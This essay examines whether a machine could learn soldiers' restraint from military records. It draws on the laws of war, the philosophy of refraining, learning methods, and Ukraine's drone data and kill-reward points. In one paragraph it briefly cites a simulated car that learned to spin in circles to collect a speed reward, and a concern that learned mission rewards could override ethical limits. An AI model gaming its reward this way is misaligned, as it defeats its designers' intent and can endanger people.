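# Learning restraint from soldiers' recorded decisions

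## Two ways to tell a machine when not to fire

A machine that helps decide when to use force needs a standard for when to hold back. Its designers can write that standard down as rules, or they can train the machine on soldiers' past decisions. Training has a particular weakness here, because a soldier who has a target in view and decides not to fire often leaves no trace, while firing usually leaves one, such as a report, a casualty or perhaps a video. How much restraint could a machine learn from such a record, and could that replace written rules?

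### What the rules allow

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to every party to a war. Its principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Rules of engagement apply only to the forces of the government or command that issues them, either for a particular mission or as standing policy. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes them as commanders' tools for regulating the use of force. They must stay within the law, but they can be stricter. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model text by officers from four countries, gives the example of a commander who forbids any attack that would foreseeably cause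 collateral damage, although the law tolerates some.

These norms mostly permit or forbid firing and rarely require it. Cole and colleagues' checklist for planning an attack is an example. The planner answers ten questions, including whether the rules authorise the attack, whether the target is on a no-strike list and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Six of the ten can end in an instruction not to attack. A planner who gets past all ten reaches "attack permitted", along with a duty to reassess if circumstances change. Any duty to attack would come from the order that assigned the mission.

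Self-defence is the main exception. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 standing rules, still current when the 2020 *Operational Law Handbook* came out, give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Some other nations treat unit self-defence as a right only. Even a duty to defend the unit does not necessarily require shooting. Under the Sanremo model, troops may use force in self-defence only when peaceful alternatives have run out, are unavailable or would not be enough. In most situations, therefore, a soldier who could lawfully fire but chooses not to has broken no rule.

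### Rules for machines, and the words in them

Several researchers have tried to apply this scheme to machines. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, distinguishes rules, which typically specify what a machine can do in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must not happen. It cites work that uses constraints to keep armed robots within the laws of war.

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, developed one version for unmanned vehicles. A designer describes the mission as a graph of goals. Each goal has up to three exits: success, irrecoverable failure, and cases where continuing would breach an ethical constraint. Software then looks for a logical proof that no possible run of the mission includes a breach. The designer can also add a constraint that makes the vehicle consult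 a human commander before using lethal force. A proof gives a strong guarantee, but only for the mission as the designer described it. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the vehicle can already recognise when a breach is imminent, and they don't model how it does so.

Recognition is hard when a rule depends on a term like "hostile intent", which US rules define as the threat of imminent use of force. A commentary at Just Security, a website on security law, gives examples from Afghanistan and Iraq. A driver speeding toward a checkpoint may be a suicide attacker or taking his pregnant wife to hospital. A man digging by the road at night may be planting a bomb, or farming while the air is cool. Cole and colleagues break hostile intent into a capability and an intention. They list possible signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon or moving within range, but warn that no checklist is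 conclusive.

The law of armed conflict does not settle the matter either, because the rule of hostile intent belongs to national rules of engagement, as Bonnie Docherty explains in *Hostile intent and civilian protection*, an interview with the humanitarian professionals' association PHAP. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) faults the American version of the rule for "excessive subjectivity" and for defining "imminent" too broadly. Imprecise definitions have also misled troops. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers deploy with an incomplete understanding of self-defence. The law does supply a default, which the US Department of Defense describes in the 2023 update of its law of war manual as a legal duty to presume that people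 are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise, but someone still has to judge what that information indicates.

### Why learn from experienced soldiers

In practice, soldiers fill these gaps with judgment. Rules of engagement seldom draw "an absolute line", as a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute put it in 1989. The comment followed an encounter near Libya in which an American fighter pilot took more precautions than the rules required, partly because he was far enough away to do so.

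Part of such judgment is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it without being able to fully explain how. An experienced soldier may see that a crowd is frightened rather than hostile but be unable to list the cues. In that case, a rule-writer who interviews the soldier will learn less than the soldier knows, whereas a machine trained on the soldier's decisions might pick up some of the rest. The training of soldiers offers a precedent for this hope. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, called rules of engagement "a matter of training, not lawyering" and criticised the habit of treating them as legislation. But such training has not always reached the troops. In the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait*, a soldier recalls that the Army drilled its recruits well in how to fire but hardly at all in when. Guidance on when to fire came in a folded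 pamphlet that began, "You have the right to use force".

The same difficulty arises in driving. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as an example of a task where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim off against another. Writing such aims by hand can go badly wrong. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, mention a simulated car that learned to spin rapidly in circles after its designers rewarded it for keeping up a high speed on the highway.

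Combat adds the further problem that experts disagree. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called In the Moment in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme starts from the observation that two seasoned leaders may make different tactical decisions in the same situation. Its manager, Matt Turek, contrasted this with self-driving cars, for which traffic signs and stable rules of the road give engineers a standard of right and wrong responses. He argued that fixed values for risk would not work in combat because situations evolve quickly and commanders' intent changes.

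The comparison with driving therefore supports both sides, because the rules of the road are firm but the judgment drivers use within them is hard to write down. To address this, the programme gives difficult scenarios to trusted people, collects the range of their responses, and checks where an algorithm's responses fall within it. It tests this method on medical triage, first in small units and then in mass-casualty events. The work is relevant to the case for modelling experienced people, but it gives no direct evidence about decisions to fire.

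### Three ways of learning from people

"Learning from soldiers" can mean several things, and they differ in what the machine receives and what it produces. Driving can illustrate them all.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which are records of the situations a driver met and what the driver did in each. From these it produces a policy, which maps any situation to the action the driver would probably take. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to produce a reward function, which scores conduct according to the goals that would explain the driving, such as making good time while keeping a safe distance. Preference learning uses a person's choices between options, such as two simulated trips along the same road, to produce a reward function that tends to score the chosen trips higher.

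A machine given a reward function must still work out which actions score well. Researchers use the term "imitation learning" differently. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as one kind of imitation learning and call the direct copying of actions behaviour cloning. Palan and colleagues use "imitation learning" only for direct copying, and the term has that narrower meaning from here on.

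The choice of method matters because how people act can differ from how they want a machine to act. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people do not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they do. A car that copied their driving would therefore be too aggressive, while one that learned from their comparisons of trips might avoid this. But each comparison provides little information, because it only ranks one trip against another, so a machine that starts with no other information needs a great many of them.

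### The argument against relying on learning

The argument at issue here concerns missing records, and would apply even to a flawless learner. Other doubts about learned restraint concern how the machine works. Brutzman and colleagues worry that in a machine guided by rewards, the reward for completing the mission may override ethical conduct, especially when the rewards are themselves learned. DARPA (2023) reported that Turek expected difficult triage decisions to need methods that do not rely mainly on training data, because methods that do can be "notoriously brittle".

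It needs a few terms. An opportunity is a moment when a soldier had a target in view and could have used force. A hold-fire decision is a decision not to fire, by someone who had the opportunity and knew it. An articulated rule is a prohibition or permission that someone states in words before the case arises. The argument then runs:

1. Restraint consists of hold-fire decisions.
2. Military records seldom include hold-fire decisions.
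3. A learner cannot acquire what its data do not distinguish.
4. No other source of data fills the gap.

Therefore, learning from soldiers' decisions cannot replace articulated rules.

Premise 1 specifies what the machine is supposed to learn. The premise is less obvious than it seems, because soldiers can also show restraint by degrees. Cole and colleagues describe a graduated use of force that runs from presence through warnings to lethal weapons. A soldier who fires a warning shot has used a weapon while still holding back. The section on what counts as restraint tests this premise.

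Premise 2 is a claim about what paperwork and sensors record. If it is true, whether a case enters the record depends on what the soldier did, which is called selection on the action. The section on what military records keep and leave out examines how far the premise holds, and for which kinds of record.

An invented case illustrates premise 3, the most technical of the four. Suppose one patrol has forty opportunities to fire and takes ten, while another has ten and takes them all. If only firing produces a report, and the ten reports happen to match, the two patrols leave identical files. A learner that treats identical files identically must reach the same result from either, even though the first patrol held fire thirty times and the second never did. People who build such systems know a milder form of this problem. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*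 (2021), a study sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, warns that learners of this kind are prone to take on the biases of their training data, and says the best remedy is to address this when collecting the data. Two sections test premise 3. The section on imitation examines what copying yields when the record is incomplete. The section on inferring limits covers constraint inference, a relative of inverse reinforcement learning that uses a person's behaviour to infer which actions they treat as ruled out, and examines whether the absence of an action from the record can itself be informative.

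Premise 4 rules out the remaining alternatives. An army short of hold-fire records could ask its soldiers to decide invented cases and train a machine on their answers, or it could start recording the decisions it now loses. The section on asking soldiers to choose discusses the first option, and the section on recording hold-fire decisions discusses the second.

Even if all four premises about learning hold, the conclusion that it cannot replace written rules also depends on those rules supplying what the learner lacks, which the section on written rules examines. The conclusion still leaves room for using both. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hybrid of rules and machine-made judgment, though one that does not learn from soldiers. A written rule allows its simulated weapon to act only if it can positively distinguish targets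 from non-targets with high confidence. Within that rule, the machine runs through scenarios to derive its own weights for protecting friendly forces and for proportionality, and then decides whether to fire.

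## What counts as restraint

The argument against relying on learning starts from the premise that restraint consists of decisions to hold fire. To make such a decision, a soldier must have an opportunity to fire, have the skill and working weapon needed to take the shot, know that they have both the opportunity and the ability, and hold fire for a reason. A report that nobody fired does not establish any of these four conditions.

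### Not firing and refraining from firing

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright worked out part of this distinction in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). He defined forbearing to do something as being able to do it on a given occasion but not doing it. A person does not forbear to close a window that is already closed, or to change the weather, because he cannot do either.

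His next chapter, *The Logic of Action*, lets us count how much the definition adds. A person might open a door, close it, hold it open against a spring that would shut it, or hold it shut against one that would open it. Each of these acts has a matching forbearance, such as leaving an open door open. Someone able to do all four acts will do exactly one of these eight things on any given occasion. "She did not close the door" rules out only one of the eight, and the remaining seven include cases where the door was closed from the start. "She forbore to close the door" leaves only one possibility. "The soldier did not fire" is the weaker kind of statement, since it is true of a soldier with an enemy in his sights and also of the same soldier asleep in barracks. Later logicians kept the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes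 a widely endorsed analysis in which to refrain is to bring it about that one does not bring something about, which does not follow from mere inaction.

Von Wright's basic definition is still too broad for a hold-fire decision, because it covers people who don't know they could act. He describes stricter versions in which the agent knows he can act, or also decides not to, or also feels tempted to. A soldier who decides to hold fire must know he can shoot and decide not to, but he need not feel tempted. Von Wright also counts a failed attempt as forbearing, so a competent soldier who pulls the trigger of a jammed rifle has forborne to shoot. He admits that one could just as well put failed attempts in a separate category, and anyone studying restraint has to separate them.

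Myles Brand proposed a stricter definition in 1971. According to Bacchini (2018), in *Reconciling omissions and causalism*, Brand held that a person refrains from an act only by doing something else in order to prevent it. Nelkin and Rickless, in *Omissions*, a review of a book by the philosopher Randolph Clarke, give the example of a police officer who keeps her arm at her side so as not to shoot a fleeing youth. If all restraint took this form, there would always be an action for a camera to film.

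Clarke thinks that refraining often involves no action. A person who decides against taking a chocolate can leave her arms hanging, and gravity will keep them there. *Negative Agency* lists conditions that are together enough for refraining. The person has the ability and opportunity to act, believes that she can, and intends not to. That intention prevents the act while leaving her free to change her mind, and she is aware that she is not acting. None of these conditions requires the refraining itself to be an event.

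Bacchini disagrees about the metaphysics. He holds that some positive action always realises an omission, as when someone omits to go to New York by watching television in San Francisco. But he accepts that one action can realise countless omissions at once. When he jogs in the park, he omits to work on his paper, fly to New Delhi and tile a bathroom floor. Similarly, a film of a soldier walking on down a street wouldn't show whether the soldier had decided to spare someone or had decided nothing.

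"Omission" is an awkward word for restraint. According to Kärki's *Evaluating action possibilities* (2024), Kent Bach, in *Refraining, Omitting, and Negative Acts* (2010), uses it only for things that the agent should have done or that others expected the agent to do. Since the rules seldom require a soldier to fire, most restraint is not an omission in this sense, and a superior has no breach of duty to investigate.

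### Restraint by degrees, and in advance

Restraint is always from a particular act, so a soldier can fire and still show restraint. A soldier who fires a warning shot over a driver's head has refrained from shooting the driver. "Holding fire" therefore has to mean not using a particular kind of force against a particular target. Some restraint of this kind leaves traces, because a warning shot uses up a round and may lead to a report.

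Other restraint happens before any opportunity to act. Kärki counts it as an intentional omission when someone who knows she is prone to do something arranges her surroundings so that she can't. *Negative actions* (2009) requires only that the act is, or was at some time, in the person's power. A soldier who fears panicking in a crowd might leave his rifle unloaded, and a commander might route a patrol around a village where a firefight would kill residents. As a result, neither faces a target and decides not to fire. The premise of learning restraint from recorded decisions fits restraint at the moment of decision better than the planning that keeps such moments from arising.

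### The lookalikes

Suppose a camera on a soldier's rifle sight films an armed man crossing a street. The man is in the frame for eight seconds, and the soldier's ammunition count is unchanged afterwards.

The soldier may not have fired because he was looking over the top of the sight and never noticed the man, because his rifle jammed, or because he froze. In Kärki's account, a person intentionally omits an act only if they have it in mind and judge it as something not to do. A frozen soldier may think of the shot, but he does not reject it. He may also have lost the control that Clarke's conditions require, since he could not have fired even if he had wanted to.

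Saving ammunition and waiting for a better shot are harder to exclude because they can meet all four conditions. A soldier down to his last magazine may see a man, know he could hit him, and decide that one man is not worth the rounds. Another may wait for the man to stop walking. Both have decided to hold fire, but few people would call them restrained, since neither objects to shooting the man.

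Restraint means holding fire for reasons that count against the harm itself, whoever inflicts it. A rough test is whether the soldier would object if a comrade with plenty of ammunition and a steady aim offered to take the shot. A soldier who was only saving rounds would welcome the help. One who suspects that the target is a farmer guarding his sheep, or fears that killing him will turn the village against the patrol, would object. The premise needs this narrower definition, which makes the evidence harder to find.

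The eight seconds of film fit all of these explanations. A maintenance log might show that the weapon jammed, and a low ammunition count would make it more plausible that the soldier was saving rounds. Neither record would show whether the soldier spared the man or was waiting for him to stand still.

### Required and discretionary restraint

A soldier's decision to hold fire is required restraint if law or orders forbid firing, and discretionary restraint if both permit it.

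Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains several rules of the first sort. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in their enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, so long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 50(1) requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether that person is one. Article 57(2)(b) comes closest to describing a hold-fire decision. It requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its law of war manual now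 contains a similar presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.

Whether restraint was required or discretionary can depend on what the soldier believed. If he doubted that the man in the street was a fighter, Article 50(1) required him to hold fire. If he was sure the man was a fighter and let him go out of pity, his restraint was discretionary. It can also depend on orders. If a commander forbids all foreseeable collateral damage, a crew that waits for bystanders to leave is obeying orders. Under looser orders, the same wait could be the crew's own choice. Soldiers also misunderstand their rules, and one who wrongly thinks a lawful shot is forbidden will describe his restraint as required, though a lawyer would call it discretionary.

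A well-known example of discretionary restraint comes from George Orwell's account of fighting in the Spanish Civil War, quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025). A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the parapet in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He explained that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature". Article 41 would not protect such a man today, since he was neither wounded nor surrendering.

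Michael Walzer discusses Orwell and four other soldiers in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The rules of war, he notes, allow soldiers to kill an enemy who is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette. Yet he thinks the five men's refusals reflect what is fundamental to those rules, because to say that someone has a right to life is to recognise a fellow creature whose person is as valuable as one's own. All five cases survive because the soldiers chose to write about them in letters and memoirs. Robert Graves's refusal fails the test of the helpful comrade because he did not try to stop another soldier from firing. While sniping in the First World War, he disliked the idea of shooting a naked man in his bath, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man.

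Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives a more recent example in *Army of None* (2018). In Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six, apparently herding goats, walked a slow loop around his team's position. The team later realised she had been carrying a radio and scouting for the Taliban. Scharre argues that scouting made her a lawful target, because the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants. He also argues that a machine built to kill lawful targets would have shot her. When the team discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her.

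This is not a clear case of restraint. The soldiers did not fully understand what the girl was doing until later, so they may not have known that she was, on Scharre's reading, a lawful target. If none of them thought of shooting her, then on Kärki's account they did not intentionally omit to do so, and their not shooting would count as forbearance only in von Wright's weakest sense. Yet never considering the shot seems at least as decent as considering it and deciding against it. If so, some of what people would want a machine to learn from soldiers is not a decision, and the premise leaves it out.

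### Whether the freedom not to kill has value

Scharre's example suggests that a weapon that fired whenever the law allowed would be worse than a soldier who sometimes did not. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, defends a version of this view, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency. He imagines an autonomous weapon that someone programs with a category of targets and that then operates without human supervision. It picks an individual in that category and kills, as programmed. A soldier at the same point might still not fire, and Leveringhaus notes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders. Removing people from that point therefore removes the last chance to revise a decision to kill.

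Critics can reply that enemy combatants have no moral claim against being killed, so removing the chance that they will be spared does not wrong them. Leveringhaus answers that morality involves more than rights. Pity and mercy can make it better to spare someone even when killing them is permissible, especially in war, where people become targets because they are combatants and often die because of where they happened to be at the time.

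Another objection is that technology took away most of this freedom long ago. NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, never saw their targets, and bombed coordinates they were given in advance. Leveringhaus replies that a pilot must still decide to press the button. But he concedes that a person supervising a fast autonomous weapon may have almost no chance to override it. In that case, he says, autonomous weapons are less unusual than they seem, and many existing weapons are more troubling.

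The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller places the human decision earlier, with the people who decide what kinds of target the machine will attack. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on his work, questions whether this amounts to the same thing, since Heller accepts that nobody can know in advance every target the machine will engage. Heller also objects, as Shany and Shereshevsky report, that anyone who counts soldiers' mercy must also count the times soldiers intentionally kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky respond that the value lies in choice itself, whatever the motive. For them, it matters that a soldier can hold fire, even on an impulse that nobody foresaw or can explain.

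Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving up the freedom to spare a combatant, since sparing him is not a duty owed to him. The argument therefore only means that defenders of autonomous weapons need a stronger case. It also conflates refusing an order with declining to use a permission. Leveringhaus says that human agency consists in refusing to carry out an order, but Orwell, as far as his account goes, had permission to fire and disobeyed nobody by holding back. A commander could welcome that kind of freedom and still punish soldiers who ignore a direct order to fire.

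A machine that learned to spare people as Orwell did would achieve much of the value of discretionary restraint, if that value lies in the lives saved. But Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the value lies in a person's freedom to choose. If they are right, the machine could match every one of Orwell's decisions and still lack the freedom that made them valuable.

### What would have happened otherwise

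To label a case as restraint, someone must judge that the soldier could have fired and would have if he had not held himself back. Both judgments are about something that did not happen. An investigator might reconstruct whether he could have fired, since that depends largely on physical facts such as range and the state of the weapon. It is harder to establish whether he would have, because that depends on his reasons, which even he may not be sure of.

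Orwell acknowledged that he held fire only "partly" because of the trousers. He also wrote that he was a poor shot, unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, and that he was thinking chiefly about getting back to his own trench. We can't tell from his account whether he would have fired at a fully dressed man.

Clarke's conditions include a similar counterfactual. He says that in the clearest cases, the intention not to act interrupts a process, such as deliberation, that would otherwise have ended in the act, but that often no such process is under way. An experienced soldier who sees at once that a crowd is frightened may never have begun to move towards firing, so it would be wrong to say he would otherwise have fired. A labeller who applied the counterfactual strictly would then discard some of the best judgment in the record.

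Nelkin and Rickless discuss two cases that expose further gaps. John sees a child struggling in the water, believes he could easily save the child, and decides not to bother. In one version, sharks he has not noticed would have eaten him before he got there. In the other, someone monitoring his thoughts would have made him decide against the rescue if he had seriously considered it. The military equivalent of the shark case is a soldier who decides to spare a man without knowing that his own rifle has jammed. He could not have fired, so this is not a hold-fire decision, but it reveals as much about his judgment as it would have with a working rifle. The equivalent of the monitor case is a drone pilot who decides not to request a strike that the commander would have refused anyway. The crew would not have fired even if the pilot had requested the strike, but the pilot still held back.

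An invented case shows how much can depend on these judgments. A drone crew has authority to kill a man who is inside a house with a concrete roof, along with his family. The crew could fire now. Instead it waits forty minutes until he walks out alone, and then kills him on an empty road. There are at least three reasons why it might have waited:

- The crew judged that the expected harm to the family would be excessive. The law then forbade the strike, and the restraint was required.
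- The crew judged that the harm would not be excessive, but did not want to kill the family. Waiting risked losing the man, so it was more than a free precaution that the law would have demanded anyway. The restraint was discretionary.
- The crew doubted that its missile would get through the roof. It was waiting for a better shot.

The video would be the same in each case, and so would the report of the strike. The reasons come apart only if one changes the facts and asks what the crew would have done:

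| Why the crew waited | If the man had been alone in the house | If the roof had been thin | If the man had been important enough to make the harm clearly proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm judged excessive | Fires at once | Waits | Fires at once |
| Unwilling to kill the family | Fires at once | Waits | Waits |
| Doubts about the missile | Waits | Fires at once | Waits |

No single video contains these comparisons, but a large collection of cases might include something close to them. So it is still an open question whether an algorithm could tell the reasons apart.

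Even the comparisons would fail if the crew had more than one sufficient reason to wait. Suppose it thought the harm to the family would be excessive and also doubted that the missile would get through the roof. With a thin roof it would still have waited because of the family, and with no family it would still have waited because of the roof. Taken one at a time, neither reason seems to have made a difference. Von Wright considered a similar puzzle in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He concluded that each of them killed the man. By the same reasoning, the crew's wait was both restraint and tactics, and a labeller who had to choose one would be partly wrong.

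## What military records keep and leave out

The argument's second premise is that military records seldom include decisions to hold fire. This matters because even a labeller who could always tell mercy from tactics would need some record of the moment. The premise is not simply true or false, because such a decision may leave no record, or anything from a forgotten video to a database entry with a reward attached.

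### Four kinds of trace

Ranked from the faintest trace to the clearest, the possibilities are these:

- Some decisions leave no trace. A soldier at a checkpoint aims at a car that is approaching too fast, sees children in the back, and lowers his rifle. The car stops, he waves it through, and nobody writes anything down.
- Some leave raw video that nobody has labelled. A drone pilot follows an armed man along a line of trees for a minute and then flies on. The camera films the whole minute, but nobody notes what the pilot decided.
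- Some leave a partial step towards firing. A mortar team asks for clearance to fire into a village and headquarters refuses, or a crew steers a missile away from its target after launch.
- A few leave a labelled entry. A Ukrainian drone unit gets a Russian soldier to surrender and uploads the video, and an analyst in Kyiv confirms the capture.

A table of decisions would leave out both the soldier at the checkpoint and the drone pilot, but for different reasons. No one recorded the soldier's decision, so the only way to recover it is to ask him, and someone would first have to know there was something to ask about. An army can fix this only for future decisions, by starting to record them.

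The video records the pilot's decision, but nobody has labelled it. As long as the video survives, an analyst can find the right minute and describe what happened. An army with enough analysts, or good enough software, could do this for years of old footage. Finding the right minute is probably easier than interpreting it, since software can already pick out armed men in video. The footage is ambiguous for the same reasons as the eight seconds of film from a rifle sight. The pilot may have spared the man, missed him, run low on battery or had orders to look for something else. Flight data and radio recordings could rule out some of these explanations, if anyone kept them with the video.

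Partial steps are more informative because they show that some of the conditions for a hold-fire decision were met. A crew that diverts a missile in flight must have known it had a target and a working weapon, so the only open question is why it changed its mind. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a 2025 report by Morais Figueiredo and Lewis for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, recommends munitions that allow a "mission abort" and procedures to "shift cold", which means guiding a weapon already in flight to a place where it will do less harm. Either action would leave a spent or recovered munition that someone has to account for.

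The same report describes how a change in the rules can create partial steps. In 2018 the Ukrainian armed forces set up a group to track civilian casualties, and it found that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of them. One reason was that using these mortars required approval from a less senior officer than using other artillery did. The armed forces responded by requiring approval from a higher level. As a side effect, more decisions now involve a request and an answer that someone could file. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis do not say whether anyone files the refusals. A team that expects a refusal may also never ask, which leaves no request to file.

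Decisions handled by several people are therefore more likely to leave a record. Calling off a planned air strike can involve intelligence officers, lawyers and an estimate of the expected damage, all of which generate paperwork. A rifleman can lower his weapon without anyone's consent, so his decision is less likely to be recorded. A machine that learned restraint from partial steps would mostly learn how headquarters staff hold back, which may differ from how soldiers do it when they can see the person in front of them.

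### What Ukraine's battlefield data describe

Ukraine is the best place to look for records of soldiers' restraint, because its forces film much of the war from drones and its government has organised the footage for training AI. The government has opened this footage to outsiders in stages.

In January 2026, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, Brave1, announced the Dataroom, a secure environment built with the American software company Palantir. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian companies could use it at first. They could train and test their models on military data about Russian aerial threats, chiefly Shahed-type attack drones, so that interceptor drones could find, classify and destroy them. Because a Shahed has no crew, letting one pass spares nobody aboard, and a model would learn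 little about restraint towards people from even a perfect record of these engagements.

The second stage came on 12 March, when Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that allies could use battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). He said the collection holds millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains that foreign companies get controlled access to data selected for their needs, while the full database stays with the Ukrainian government.

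Britain then became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training military AI. The two countries signed the agreement on 24 August, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, plus sensor data covering millions of detected objects, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Most of this data comes from Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to combine battlefield information.

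The published descriptions agree that the annotations label what was in front of the camera. Livingstone lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shahed drones and reconnaissance drones. Antoniuk writes that the data train models to recognise and classify objects. *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) quotes Fedorov as saying that the data already train neural networks to detect ground and air targets automatically in Delta.

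None of the accounts cited here mentions a label for what a drone's operator decided, or why. The Reuters report carried by the news site ThePrint mentions training models to recognise "the behaviour of people and machines on the battlefield", which might include operators, but the examples in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* are of targets, such as a soldier who jumps or a driver who swerves to avoid a drone. The Ukrainian government may hold labels for operators' decisions in the part of the database it keeps to itself, but it has not said so.

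As a result, the collection may contain many decisions to hold fire that nobody has marked. A frame labelled "infantry" looks the same whether the operator attacked a second later or flew away. Someone with the full videos could check what happened next, but a foreign company with a selection of frames could not. Ukraine also anonymises the data, releases it after a delay and prevents British companies from downloading it. It has good reasons to protect troops who are still fighting, but these precautions would make it harder for an outside researcher to find a pilot and ask about a particular flight.

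There is far more video than annotated frames. According to Antoniuk, the defence ministry has said that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month. This makes the premise doubtful for raw video, where hold-fire decisions may be common, but it looks sound for labelled data, at least on the public evidence.

Subtracting drone strikes from detected targets does not show how often someone held fire. The trade publication Resilience Media reports that Ukrainian drones recorded about 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, of which roughly 240,000 killed or critically wounded people. It also reports that the Avengers software detects upwards of 12,000 targets a week, or about 620,000 a year. Detections that led to no strike might be cases where someone held fire, but these totals can't be used to count them because the strikes outnumber the detections.

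This cannot work, because there are more strikes than detections. Operators evidently strike many targets that the software did not flag, or strike some targets several times, and the software may count the same tank every time it reappears. A detected target is also an opportunity to strike only if someone has an armed drone within reach. Matching each detection to what happened afterwards would be more useful, because it would produce a list of people and vehicles that were seen but not struck. Analysts would still have to separate those that an operator spared from those for which no drone was available.

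### Points for kills and captures

Ukraine does have a large collection of labelled engagement records, and it rewards its soldiers for supplying them. The Army of Drones Bonus, better known as e-Points, works as follows, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*:

1. A unit films its attack and uploads the video. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* adds that each submission needs at least two supporting videos.
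2. Analysts in Kyiv study the footage, verify the result, and classify the target as "hit" or "destroyed".
3. The unit receives points that depend on the target. The government changes the values as its military priorities change.
4. The unit spends its points on drones and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market, which offers more than 1,600 products. The defence ministry pays the manufacturers.

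In 2025, Brave1 told the BBC that a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20. The reward for killing a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6 because Russia was sending more small groups on foot or on motorbikes. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, gives 12 points for a casualty, which fits the Washington Post's report that officials doubled the reward in autumn 2025.

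The scheme is big enough to matter as a source of data. Fedorov told the BBC that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units took part, and Petrov reports that they earned 914,101 points in a single month. *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, announces the scheme's extension to snipers, army aviation and the mobile groups that shoot down drones. Units can also earn points for some work that involves no shooting, such as reconnaissance or delivering supplies by unmanned vehicle. But Fedorov summarises the principle as "the more targets they destroy, the more points they earn", and a pilot who simply lets a man go has nothing to submit for points.

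Captures are the exception. One of the analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. (The Washington Post reported in 2026 that the point values are classified, so it is unclear whether the ratio stayed the same after the later increases.) Because of this reward, the records show one kind of restraint. If a drone pilot could have killed a man but got him to surrender instead, there is a video that an official has checked, and the database distinguishes the surrender from a kill.

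The label is still a poor guide to why the pilot held fire. A pilot who spares a soldier who has clearly surrendered is showing required restraint, while one who gives an enemy the opportunity to surrender is usually showing discretionary restraint. An entry that records only a capture does not distinguish these pilots from each other or from one who wanted the points. The pilot who wanted the points is not restrained in the sense that matters here, because his reason has nothing to do with the harm to the man. He would still pass the test of the helpful comrade, since he would object to a comrade taking the shot because he would lose his reward.

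Capture records also include restraint only when it ends with a prisoner. If the man ignores the drone and escapes, or if the pilot takes pity on him, as Orwell did, and flies off, the unit has no capture to claim.

The rewards may also affect the rest of the record. A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Fedorov said that when the government changes the point values, "we can see how motivation changes". A machine that copied a pilot's target choices from 2026 might therefore learn which targets the ministry rewarded that year rather than the pilot's own judgment of whom to attack.

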